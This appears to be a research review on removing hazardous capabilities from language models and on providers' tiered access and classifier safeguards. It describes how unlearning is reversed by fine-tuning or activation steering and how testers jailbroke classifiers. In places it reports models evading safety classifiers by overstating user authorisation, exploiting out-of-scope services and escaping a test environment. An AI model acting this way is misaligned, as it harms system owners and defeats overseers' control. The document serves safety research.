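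*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies selective gradient masking to a mixture-of-experts model that has already been pretrained. Each layer of such a model contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The method adds removable experts and continues training so that hazardous text changes only these experts and the router. General text trains the original experts with the removable ones switched off, which should make the hazardous knowledge in the original experts fade. Developers would not need a new pretraining run. But the attention layers and other shared parameters stay frozen, so they keep any hazardous knowledge they learned earlier. Only a recovery test can show how useful that knowledge would be to an attacker.

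## Recovery experiments: capabilities removed after training

Filtering and removable modules both require the developer to choose what to remove before pretraining. Unlearning starts from a finished model, so a developer can apply it to a subject that nobody considered dangerous during pretraining. It also avoids retraining without the unwanted data, which *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes as impractical for large models.

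Unlearning takes very little compute. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2027) compared twelve methods and ran each for only 125 training steps, with four texts per step. The developer also has far less text to label, usually under 0.01% of the pretraining data according to Lee and colleagues, whereas a filter has to check all of it.

### Three families of methods

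Every method needs a forget set of texts on the unwanted subject and a retain set of texts on subjects the model should keep. Training then adjusts the parameters *θ* to minimise

*ℓ*<sub>forget</sub>(*θ*) + *λ* *ℓ*<sub>retain</sub>(*θ*)

The forget loss is low when the model performs badly on the forget set, the retain loss is low when it still performs well on the retain set, and *λ* sets the balance between them. Methods differ mainly in the forget loss, which Fan and colleagues use to sort them into three families.

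One family of methods pushes the model's outputs away from the forget set. The simplest, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training, so that the model gives the correct next token a lower and lower probability. It has no built-in stopping point and can leave a model unable to write sensible text. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) compares the model with its original version and pushes less hard once the probability has fallen well below the original model's.

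Another family of unlearning methods scrambles the model's internal representations (the activations in its middle layers). The third trains the model to reject questions about the forget domain, for example by answering "I don't know", which is hard to distinguish from refusal training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), as used here, trains a model to prefer a refusal to the correct answer. Fan and colleagues count DPO as unlearning, while other researchers use it as their example of ordinary safety training.

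### RMU and WMDP

The best-known method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), belongs to the scrambling family. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced both RMU and the test that most later work uses, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). According to *ICCU* (2026), WMDP has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Researchers usually pair it with MMLU, which covers 57 academic and professional subjects, to see how much general knowledge the model has kept.

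RMU works as follows:

1. Choose a layer of the model and draw a random list of numbers, *u*, as long as the layer's list of activations. The same *u* serves for the whole procedure.
2. Run a text from the forget set through the model and measure how far the layer's activations are from *c* × *u*, where the constant *c* sets the size of the target.
3. Run a text from the retain set through both the model and an untouched copy of the original, and measure how far apart their activations are.
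4. Adjust the parameters in a few neighbouring layers to reduce both distances, then repeat with new texts.

The loss for a forget text *x*<sub>f</sub> and a retain text *x*<sub>r</sub> is

‖*M*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*x*<sub>f</sub>) − *c* *u*‖<sup>2</sup> + *α* ‖*M*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*x*<sub>r</sub>) − *M*<sub>0</sub>(*x*<sub>r</sub>)‖<sup>2</sup>

where *M*<sub>*θ*</sub> gives the activations of the model in training, *M*<sub>0</sub> gives those of the original, and *α* weights the second distance. After this training, any question about dangerous pathogens produces much the same noise at the chosen layer, and the later layers have little to work with.

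A low score on a test of hazardous knowledge doesn't show that the knowledge has left a model's parameters. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei et al., 2024) reports that RMU, an unlearning method, lowered the score of the open-weight model Zephyr-7B from 64.4% to 29.9% on WMDP-Bio, where guessing gets 25%. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by only one point. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that lowered the same model's WMDP-Cyber score from 43.1% to 26.5% by redirecting its activations while it ran, without changing any parameters.

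### Retraining on some facts and testing others

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) describes another way to tell whether fine-tuning has recovered old knowledge or taught it again. Deeb and Roger collected facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events, and applied unlearning to all of them. They then retrained the model on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. Because the retraining data contained nothing about the test facts, any that the model recovered must have remained in its parameters after unlearning.

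Their definition of removal is strict. Let *Y* be whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If an unlearning method *U* has really removed this fact from the parameters *θ*, the resulting parameters should be the same, apart from random variation, as they would be if the answer were 1949. In information theory notation, *I*(*U*(*θ*); *Y*) = 0, which means the parameters carry no information about *Y*.

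Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. For each set of facts, they retrained on 628 questions and tested on 157. The sets covered twentieth-century events, MMLU subjects with little in common, and WMDP questions with overlapping ones removed. They tried RMU, gradient ascent balanced by ordinary training on the retain set, and training on wrong answers. For each method, they used settings that reduced the model's accuracy on the retain set by at most 5%.

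For facts from pretraining, the retrained models reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. This ratio somewhat overstates the recovery, because guessing alone gets a quarter of four-option questions right. If the original scored 60%, for example, a retrained model at 88% of that would score 52.8%. Its margin over guessing would be about four fifths of the original's, which is still most of the knowledge. Stronger unlearning did little to prevent recovery. Even when RMU had reduced accuracy on other questions to 25%, most of the forgotten dates came back.

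The exception was a set of invented birthdays, which Deeb and Roger had taught the model by fine-tuning. The recovery rate was below 35% for two of the three methods, and guessing alone would give at least 25%. Deeb and Roger conclude that experiments that teach a model new facts and then remove them may overestimate how well unlearning works on knowledge from pretraining.

They also checked that their test could detect knowledge that was hidden but still present. They taught a model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half, so the facts had to remain in the first. Accuracy on the targeted birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on some of them quickly brought accuracy on the others back to 83%.

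The test can show that knowledge is still there, but it can't prove that the knowledge is gone, since a removal method might hide each fact in a different part of the model. It also works only for facts, because skills such as programming or hacking are hard to divide into halves that don't help with each other. Evidence about skills therefore has to come from comparisons with a filtered model.

### Ten harmless examples

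Łucki and colleagues needed much less retraining. They fine-tuned three versions of Zephyr-7B on ten examples from the retain set, which by design contains none of the dangerous material.

| Treatment | WMDP-Bio after treatment | WMDP-Bio after ten examples | MMLU after treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.4% | – | 58.1% |
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% | 57.1% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% | 52.1% |
| Refusal training (DPO) | 27.9% | 57.0% | 49.7% |

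The RMU model regained 92% of the accuracy it had lost, compared with 80% for the model with refusal training. RMU was therefore easier to undo than refusal training, the ordinary safeguard it was meant to improve on, although it did less harm to general knowledge. With 1,000 harmless examples, all three models recovered fully.

Łucki and colleagues also restored the RMU model to 64.7% accuracy by altering its activations while it ran. Since this changed no parameters, essentially all of the tested knowledge must have survived unlearning. Reading off the same model's provisional answer at each layer gave only 31.8% accuracy, so an auditor relying on this method would also have wrongly concluded that the knowledge was gone.

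RMU's developers designed it for hosted models whose users can't access the parameters, and they had already reported that fine-tuning undoes it. The result matters more for open-weight releases and for claims that the knowledge is gone.

### New inhibitors on top of old knowledge

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Erase or Hide?* for why so little retraining is enough to recover an unlearned answer. They estimated how much each neuron raises or lowers the probability of that answer. After unlearning, the neurons that raise it kept most of their influence, which suggests that the answer was not erased. Other neurons had begun to lower the probability. If so, retraining only has to disturb these newly suppressing neurons for the answer to return.

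Yang and colleagues built a method that penalises the growth of such inhibitors, and tested it on facts about celebrities in two models with 3 billion parameters. They retrained each model on a tenth of the forgotten facts and tested it on the others, all of which it had been getting wrong. In the Llama model, accuracy on these rose to 53% after RMU, 18% after plain NPO and 15% after the new method. The new method's advantage over NPO was larger in the Qwen model, at 5% against 23%, but it shrank when they retrained on three tenths of the facts, and accuracy reached 29% even with the new method. Penalising inhibitors therefore seems to help, but not to erase the facts reliably.

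### How newer methods compare

The 2024 experiments mostly tested methods that were not designed to survive retraining. Fan and colleagues applied twelve methods, four of them designed to be robust, to the biology knowledge of Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

They first found that multiple-choice scores can mislead even before anyone tries to recover the knowledge. NPO and RMU left the model with almost the same WMDP score, 28% and 27%. When the model had to answer in its own words, 16% of answers still contained the correct fact after RMU and 2% after NPO, compared with 70% for the original model. ELM, a method that trains rejections, left the correct fact in 38% of answers. NPO's rate was so low partly because the model had trouble writing at all. It answered one question about RNA viruses by repeating a meaningless fragment, and it scored 46% on MMLU, while the RMU version scored 60%.

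Fan and colleagues fine-tuned each model either on the forget set, for 100 steps of four texts each, or on unrelated tasks such as mathematics problems, for 250 steps of 32 examples each. Fine-tuning on the forget set restored more of the removed capability. Among the methods without special protection, those that push outputs away best resisted fine-tuning on the forget set, but RMU resisted fine-tuning on unrelated tasks better than NPO did. This seems to conflict with Łucki and colleagues' results after fine-tuning on ten harmless examples. A likely reason is that those ten examples came from a retain set covering subjects such as general biology, which is much closer to virology than mathematics is.

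Most of the protected methods were better at resisting both kinds of fine-tuning and jailbreaks, but the protection also weakened other abilities. TAR (tampering attack resistance), which adds protection to RMU, reduced correct free answers to zero but made the model noticeably worse at following instructions and solving mathematics problems. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) suggests that such damage arises partly because methods like RMU disturb activations without regard to which features they carry.

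Fan and colleagues still rank RMU as the best compromise between forgetting and usefulness before any attack. RMU also remains a standard baseline. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports a method that slightly outperforms it on WMDP and MMLU in models with 8 and 34 billion parameters, but better scores on these tests are weak evidence about whether removed capabilities can be recovered.

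### Rehearsing the attack during unlearning

TAR and several later methods simulate an attacker during unlearning. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (Sondej, Yang and colleagues, 2025) argues that once part of a network becomes inactive, backpropagation can no longer locate it, so further unlearning doesn't weaken it. Retraining a copy of the model reactivates that part, so unlearning can target it again. This reasoning fits the view that inhibitors keep the knowledge dormant.

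Their method, MUDMAN, periodically copies the model and trains the copy on the forget set, as an attacker would. It then calculates which changes would make the copy worse at the forget domain and applies them to the main model. Before doing so it discards every change that would harm the retain domain. If *g*<sub>u</sub> is the unlearning gradient for one parameter and *g*<sub>r</sub> is the gradient for the retain set, the method uses

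*g* = *g*<sub>u</sub> if the two have the same sign, and 0 otherwise.

Finally, MUDMAN rescales the changes so that unlearning doesn't slow down as the gradients shrink. Sondej and colleagues removed each component in turn and found that discarding harmful changes accounted for most of the benefit. After the same amount of relearning, MUDMAN did 40% better than TAR on their measure. They rejected any setting that lowered the model's MMLU score by more than one percentage point.

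This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited. The largest model had about a billion parameters and scored only 43.5% on WMDP-Bio after the same relearning, even without unlearning. The version of TAR in the comparison lacked its usual first stage. Sondej and colleagues also chose the settings for every method by running hundreds of trials against one fixed relearning procedure, so a different procedure might well recover more of the removed knowledge. They say the test by Deeb and Roger would be needed to settle whether MUDMAN removes knowledge or makes it harder to recover.

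Other attempts at robustness have removed more general knowledge. *SAUL* (2026) compares methods tuned to forget equally well on WMDP. A method designed to resist relearning scored 41.4% on MMLU, while one of the other methods scored 53.5%.

### Copying the behaviour into a new network

Lee and colleagues instead discarded the old parameters. In the experiment described earlier, their bilingual model kept traces of Korean that a new network trained on the same outputs did not have. They therefore applied ordinary unlearning to a model and then used distillation, which means they trained a new network, starting from random parameters, to reproduce the model's outputs.

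Knowledge of Korean survives in the old network because unlearning only needs to keep it out of the outputs. The new network starts with no Korean and learns only from those outputs. If they contain nothing useful about Korean, training does not reward building the skill, even in a hidden form. In some of the experiments, the new network relearned the removed skill almost as slowly as a filtered model did.

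Any unwanted capability that still shows in the first model's outputs will pass to the copy, along with any damage. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU left 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on multiplication and division, while MaxEnt left 80% and 1.3%. The copy of the RMU model was also less resistant to relearning than the copy of the MaxEnt model. *DUET* (2026) reports that copying a model badly damaged by gradient ascent produced a copy with both poor forgetting and poor general knowledge.

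Training a whole new network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old one and repairing it. Their method, UNDO, mixes the unlearned parameters with random noise *N*:

*θ*<sub>damaged</sub> = (1 − *α*) *θ*<sub>unlearned</sub> + *α* *β* *N*

Setting *α* to 0 leaves the network unchanged, and setting both *α* and *β* to 1 resets it completely. The damaged network then learns to reproduce the unlearned model's outputs. More damage makes the network more resistant to relearning the removed capability but takes longer to repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model trained on filtered data, using 60–80% of the computation needed to retrain from scratch.

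That computation comes on top of the original training run. A provider that wants a full model for vetted users and a restricted one for the public would need the computation of 1.6 to 1.8 training runs for the pair, 10–20% less than the two runs needed with filtering. Training one filtered model and adding the missing subject to a copy would take even less computation, but only a developer who planned ahead could do this. UNDO makes more sense for a developer who already has a full model and can't label its training data. It also suits a developer who intends to distil the model anyway, as many do to get a smaller and cheaper version, because unlearning beforehand then adds little computation.

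UNDO's close match with filtering comes from tests on small models trained on languages and arithmetic. For WMDP, Lee and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B, an open-weight model with about 2 billion parameters. UNDO slowed relearning in both biology and cybersecurity but lowered MMLU scores by an average of 4.88%, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that the repair was too short, since it used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining. Nobody has yet shown that UNDO with a full repair would nearly match filtering on virology, as it did on Korean.

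### Cutting out harmful answers

If a capability depended on a small set of parameters that nothing else used, a developer could remove it by deleting them. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (first released in April 2026), Orgad, Wei and colleagues looked for such a set. They estimated how much each parameter contributes to harmful answers, excluded those that ordinary tasks also need, and set the rest to zero.

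The deleted parameters made up only 0.0005–0.001% of the model, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. Deleting them made harmful answers much rarer, even under jailbreaks, and mostly preserved general performance. Instruction following declined the most. Under one set of multilingual jailbreaks, harmfulness fell by more than 99% in all three models tested. But when the prompt contained 256 examples of harmful exchanges, it fell by over 90% in the two Qwen models and by only 44% in the Llama model.

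Deleting parameters doesn't seem to have removed the models' knowledge of dangerous subjects. Deleting the parameters behind malware answers also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm, which don't rely on the same facts as malware. The altered models could still explain why a request was dangerous. Fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers, though some followed the right format but contained nothing usable.

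Orgad and colleagues then tried the same method on factual knowledge, using general trivia questions. This time, factual accuracy and the ability to produce harmful answers fell in roughly equal proportion. It therefore seems that a small set of parameters controls whether an ordinary model produces harmful answers, but that no such set holds its factual knowledge. The trivia covered many subjects, so the experiment doesn't rule out that a narrow one such as virology could be separated more cleanly. Still, developers have little reason to expect that they can cut virology out of a finished model unless they arranged during training for that knowledge to collect in one place.

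### Which claims of absence unlearned models meet

Someone who asks an unlearned model a plain question usually gets a refusal, a wrong answer or nonsense, which is close to what the refusal claim requires. Even this isn't reliable, because the RMU and ELM models gave some correct facts in their free-form answers.

Some methods stop particular sets of prompts from recovering the removed capability. RMU failed to do this when Łucki and colleagues added a specially optimised opening to the questions, which raised the model's WMDP-Bio score to 53.9%. The protected methods did better in the jailbreak tests by Fan and colleagues, but they often made the model less useful.

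For the standard methods, the fine-tuning claim fails with as few as ten examples. For TAR, MUDMAN and similar methods, it can hold at somewhat larger budgets, but the published tests are still small. For example, Fan and colleagues used 100 steps on the forget set, whereas the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood about 10,000 steps.

Standard unlearning also does not meet the comparison claim. In the Wikipedia experiment described earlier, a model treated with RMU relearned biology far faster than the filtered models did. Distillation into new or heavily damaged parameters has come close to meeting it, but only in small experimental models. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research up to mid-2026 on methods that edit an existing model, and found none that makes the model equivalent to one retrained without the unwanted data.

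## Developers' records: hosted models sold in tiers

OpenAI and Anthropic run the two largest tier systems, and both rely mainly on access restrictions. Both have published figures on how often their safeguards stop dangerous requests, and some on how often the safeguards stop harmless ones. These figures can't show that a capability is absent from the model, since the companies offer that capability to vetted customers.

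### OpenAI's levels of access

IT Magazine's *OpenAI verschärft Sicherheitskonzept für eigene KI-Modelle* reports that OpenAI decided in December 2025 to plan for each new model as if it could support highly capable attacks. Its models' success rate in capture-the-flag exercises had risen from 27% for GPT-5 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Two months later, OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, which ties permission for high-risk security work to the user's identity. Research teams that needed an even more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only programme. Even trusted users may not use the models to steal data, create or spread malware, or run destructive or unauthorised tests.

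OpenAI then began to train separate models for the top level. It gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to a limited group of vetted experts, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. In May it gave GPT-5.5-Cyber to people who defend critical infrastructure. Claw Times describes three levels of access then. The public had GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards. Verified defenders had the same model with more precise safeguards, for work such as reviewing code, analysing malware and checking that a patch works. The third level, GPT-5.5-Cyber, could also help with penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) and controlled tests of exploits.

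The present names date from August. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced Daybreak Blue, which it recommends to most defenders, and Daybreak Red, for those whose authorised work includes developing exploits or staging attacks. Blue customers use the general model GPT-5.6 Sol without the system-level safeguards that screen the public's security requests. Red customers can use GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI made by training Sol further, partly to improve some specialised skills and partly to make it refuse less. (OpenAI's model for biology, GPT-Rosalind, is also a separate specialised model.)

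Both levels are open to approved individuals and organisations. OpenAI verifies their identity, requires legal attestations, restricts them to approved uses and monitors what they do. Since September it has also required individual members to log in with a hardware security key, a physical device that makes an approved account harder to steal.

### What the completion rates measure

To compare the levels, OpenAI put together a set of requests for advanced offensive work, such as chaining exploits, bypassing a login check or gaining higher permissions on a computer than the user should have. It then counted how often each model completed the requests.

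| Level | Who can use it | Model | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | GPT-5.6 Sol with all safeguards | 1.5% |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved defenders | GPT-5.6 Sol without system-level safeguards | 2.0% |
| Daybreak Red, older model | Approved specialists in offensive work | GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| Daybreak Red, newer model | Approved specialists in offensive work | GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

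Removing the outer safeguards made almost no difference on this set, so the model's own refusal training must account for nearly all the refusals at the Blue level. The half-point gap between the first two rows may be due to chance. If the answers were independent, detecting a gap that small would take several thousand requests, and OpenAI doesn't give the size of the set.

Blue may still be useful to defenders. The set measures what GPT-5.6-Cyber adds, so it focuses on offensive work and leaves out the code review and malware analysis that Blue is meant for. Completion rates for ordinary defensive requests would show how much Blue helps, but the announcement doesn't give them.

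One of the requests is for a Mac program that bypasses the system's password store and decrypts cookies saved by Chrome. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber agreed to write it. Someone testing an employer's laptops might need such a program, but it is close to the credential theft that OpenAI had trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse six months earlier. At the Red level, the model therefore rarely refuses a request because of its wording, so protection depends on whom OpenAI admits and how well it monitors them.

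These rates measure willingness more than skill. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, into full exploits, the best performer in the standard setting was GPT-5.6 Sol on Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better on another exploit benchmark but scored below Sol on a test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities, which OpenAI attributes to its shorter reports. Yet Sol on Blue declined 98% of one set of offensive requests, so whether it refuses evidently depends a good deal on how a task is presented. The 2.0% is therefore a poor guide to the most a Blue customer could get from it.

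### What the limits on Astra hold back

In August, OpenAI delayed its next model, GPT-6 Astra, because it had reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). "Critical" is a rating in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. Mathrubhumi (2026) explains that a model with this rating can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without step-by-step human guidance. When Astra came out in September, the blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) described the released version as the model without the part that had earned it the rating.

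Later results suggest that OpenAI blocked the capability, although that description might imply that it was removed. In November OpenAI gave selected Red customers GPT-6 Cyber, which it also rates Critical. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that this model completed 95% of the tasks on a benchmark called RemoteExploitBench, while Astra on Daybreak Blue refused them all. GPT-6 Cyber failed only one task, so the benchmark must have had about 20. The refusals are no evidence of how many tasks Astra could complete if it attempted them.

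The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tested Astra with its safeguards switched off. In December 2026 it published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that took five months to build and, unlike the Institute's earlier networks, had no planted route for the attacker. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the Institute had predicted no model released in 2026 would crack it.

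In the test described in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), each model started connected to the network but had no login details. It had to recover a scrambled form of the research department administrator's password, which would give it control of the department's Windows machines. The Institute told the models only the objective, so they had to work out their own methods and build or repair their own tools.

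| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The earlier calculation for runs of failures also works for runs of successes. If a model's true success rate is *p*, the chance of 12 successes in a row is *p*<sup>12</sup>, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.78. GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network is therefore very likely above 78%.

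Real networks would differ from Zero Energy in several ways. Its machines ran automated protection, but nobody was defending it. One Windows security feature was off, and the software lacked the latest patches. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* also reports a setup error that gave the models more access to internal systems than the Institute had intended. This let them skip breaking in from outside, which might be the hardest part of a real attack. The Institute still regards the results as a minimum, because better tools, a larger budget or a human partner could improve them.

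Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also found a large rise in ability. On its hard challenges, which involve real software and hardware, the success rate was 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 39% for GPT-6 Astra. Neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult class.

The Zero Energy results show that the Astra models have a serious hacking capability behind their safeguards. They don't measure the safeguards, so they don't show how often a member of the public could get this help. They do show that a safeguard failure would be more serious than before, because a jailbreak that let an attacker run GPT-6.2 Astra without interruption would give access to work that costs a few hundred dollars at most and that the previous generation couldn't do at all.

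Looser safeguards also create a risk that vetting customers can't remove, because the model may attack systems that an honest customer never authorised it to touch. ETV Bharat reports that in OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6-Cyber exploited services outside the approved scope in about 5.5% of cases, and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports that OpenAI had trained GPT-6 Cyber on a simulation of an incident over the summer in which its models escaped a test environment and broke into an online code repository. OpenAI also added stricter identity checks and more monitoring.

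### One Claude model under two names

Anthropic began by releasing Claude Mythos Preview only to a group of defenders and critical software providers in April 2026, through Project Glasswing. The model was far better than Anthropic's earlier models at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. By June, the project had grown from about 50 organisations to roughly 200 in more than 15 countries, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026).

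The successor came out that month as Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report for the launch, confirms that the two have the same weights. Glasswing partners received the model with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Anthropic also planned a programme for biologists that lifts the biology and chemistry safeguards but keeps the cybersecurity ones.

When a request is flagged, the public gets only the abilities of a weaker model, which at launch was Claude Opus 4.8. In one test of hacking ability, Anthropic gave each model a set of crashes from Firefox 147 and asked it to turn them into an exploit. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 produced a full working exploit in 221 of 250 attempts (88.4%), while Opus 4.8 did so in 8.8%. The test environment lacked some of the browser's usual defences, so neither rate would apply to an attack on an ordinary Firefox user.

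### What happens to a flagged request

When a Fable 5 user asks for an exploit for a browser flaw, a probe screens the request, as it does all traffic. The probe is a detector that reads the model's internal activations. If it flags the request, it passes the conversation to a safety classifier, a separate language model. Anthropic trained the classifier on prohibited exchanges about hacking and on attacks generated by its own automated testers, with extra weight on long tasks in which the model uses tools. The results from the probe and the classifier together determine whether the conversation is blocked.

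In Anthropic's apps, the request then goes to Opus 4.8, which has its own safeguards and may also decline. Users see a notice naming the model that handled the request. Developers who use Fable 5 through the programming interface get no automatic fallback by default. They receive a refusal with a code for the category, and can choose to have another model handle the request.

The safeguards can take many turns to act. Anthropic ran Fable 5 on the 41 V8 flaws from ExploitBench, making five attempts at each flaw with each of two ways of prompting, for a total of 410 episodes. The safeguards flagged 407 of them, after an average of 27 turns. Because the classifiers fired so consistently in all its hacking tests, Anthropic concludes that Fable 5 gives attackers no more help than Opus 4.8 does. The tests didn't include attempts to evade the safeguards, so this conclusion applies only to people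 who ask openly.

Anthropic limited Fable 5's usefulness for building leading AI models to avoid speeding up rival developers. Originally, it didn't tell users when it applied this limit, as iTnews reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use*. In the first version of the system card, Anthropic described weakening the model itself, for example by altering the prompt or its internal activations, on an estimated 0.03% of traffic. Within two days, it had changed this safeguard to an ordinary fallback to an Opus model. A hidden restriction like this would make evaluation much harder, because an outside tester who sees a poor answer can't tell whether the model is unable to do better or the provider is holding it back.

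### Trying to get past the classifiers

To test whether attackers could evade its safeguards, Anthropic wrote offensive tasks that its older models Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete. If an attacker failed, it was therefore probably because the safeguards had worked, not because the task was too hard. The tasks included exploiting vulnerabilities, writing ransomware and taking over a target system. Testers looked for task-specific jailbreaks, which unlock one task, and universal jailbreaks, which unlock most or all of them.

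| Testers | What they attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | Two task-specific jailbreaks, none universal |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions, then some steps of longer attacks |
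| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt one earlier attack | A working Firefox exploit, but nothing universal |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns a task | 5% of tasks completed |

In its launch announcement, Anthropic wrote that an external bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. According to the system card, this figure comes from the public competition, whose participants attacked Opus 4.8. The defences weren't identical to Fable 5's, because Anthropic used the same classifier but had to train a different probe. The 1,000 hours is also an estimate, and it averages 36 seconds for each of the 100,000 attempts, so many of the attempts can't have been elaborate.

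The private competition did use Fable 5. By the rule of three, its 2,000 failures put the success rate below 0.15% per submission, but only for those participants and the methods available to them. Nobody in either competition could automate attacks through the programming interface or rewind a conversation after a block. Anthropic's automated attacker could rewind, which it used to split tasks into smaller pieces. It completed 5% of the tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 and 73% on Opus 4.7 with their default safeguards. Anthropic doesn't consider the 5% a significant weakness because some of the tasks were simple and dual-use.

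Tests with new attacks revealed more than tests with known ones. One outside partner tried harmful single requests with 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. The Institute's staff developed their own jailbreak and within hours got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. By launch, they couldn't reliably get it to complete a long attack, but they were still working on it. They warned that the time they had spent wasn't a measure of how strong the safeguards were.

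Anthropic expects the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but not to be unbreakable, and it relies on noticing and repairing a breach before many people use it. To help with this, it keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, including that of business customers. After a reported bypass led to Fable 5's withdrawal in June, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

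The classifiers may also have to guard against the model's own behaviour. In the safety report for the next version, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes rare cases during internal use in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These and similar cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the answers that Anthropic monitored, but a provider that handles a very large number of requests would still see them regularly.

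Classifiers offer no protection once someone has stolen the weights. Anthropic thinks a sophisticated, well-resourced state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of obtaining Mythos 5's biology capabilities without safeguards, for instance by theft. The company doesn't believe such states are prioritizing this.

### The price of blocking widely

At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback, based on early data. This is an average over all users, most of whom have no reason to ask about exploits or viruses. The security-testing firm CovertSwarm objected in *Claude Fable 5*, "For anyone running security work, that 5% is the job."

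As long as attacks are rare, most users affected by fallbacks will probably be harmless, even with a good classifier. Anthropic doesn't know how many users are malicious, but suppose one session in 1,000 were malicious and the classifiers caught every one. At a fallback rate of 5%, 50 of the 1,000 sessions would fall back, and 49 of those would be legitimate. At a rate of 1%, ten would fall back, and nine would be legitimate.

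Biologists were the most affected at first, because Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company narrowed the classifier in August. Staff rewrote the rules for prohibited and permitted content, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In testing, this reduced biology fallbacks, in which a weaker model handles the request, by about 85%. People can now ask Fable 5 about lab results, symptoms and coursework. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research.

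Anthropic didn't publish how many of the original fallbacks were mistakes, but the reduction allows a rough estimate. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally flags harmful and dual-use research, so the requests that now get through are mainly ones the company considers benign. By that standard, about 85% of the earlier biology fallbacks were false alarms. The true share is probably higher, because the new classifier's safety margin still catches some harmless requests.

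Blocks fell again with Fable 5.2 in November, by about 55% compared with Fable 5.1. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives figures of about 60% for cybersecurity and 40% for biology, from early testing in three of Anthropic's products. If those two subjects account for nearly all blocks, about three quarters of the blocks under Fable 5.1 concerned cybersecurity (0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%). This fits the expectation that restrictions burden programmers more than biologists. Fewer blocks are an improvement only if the classifier doesn't also miss more attacks, and Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

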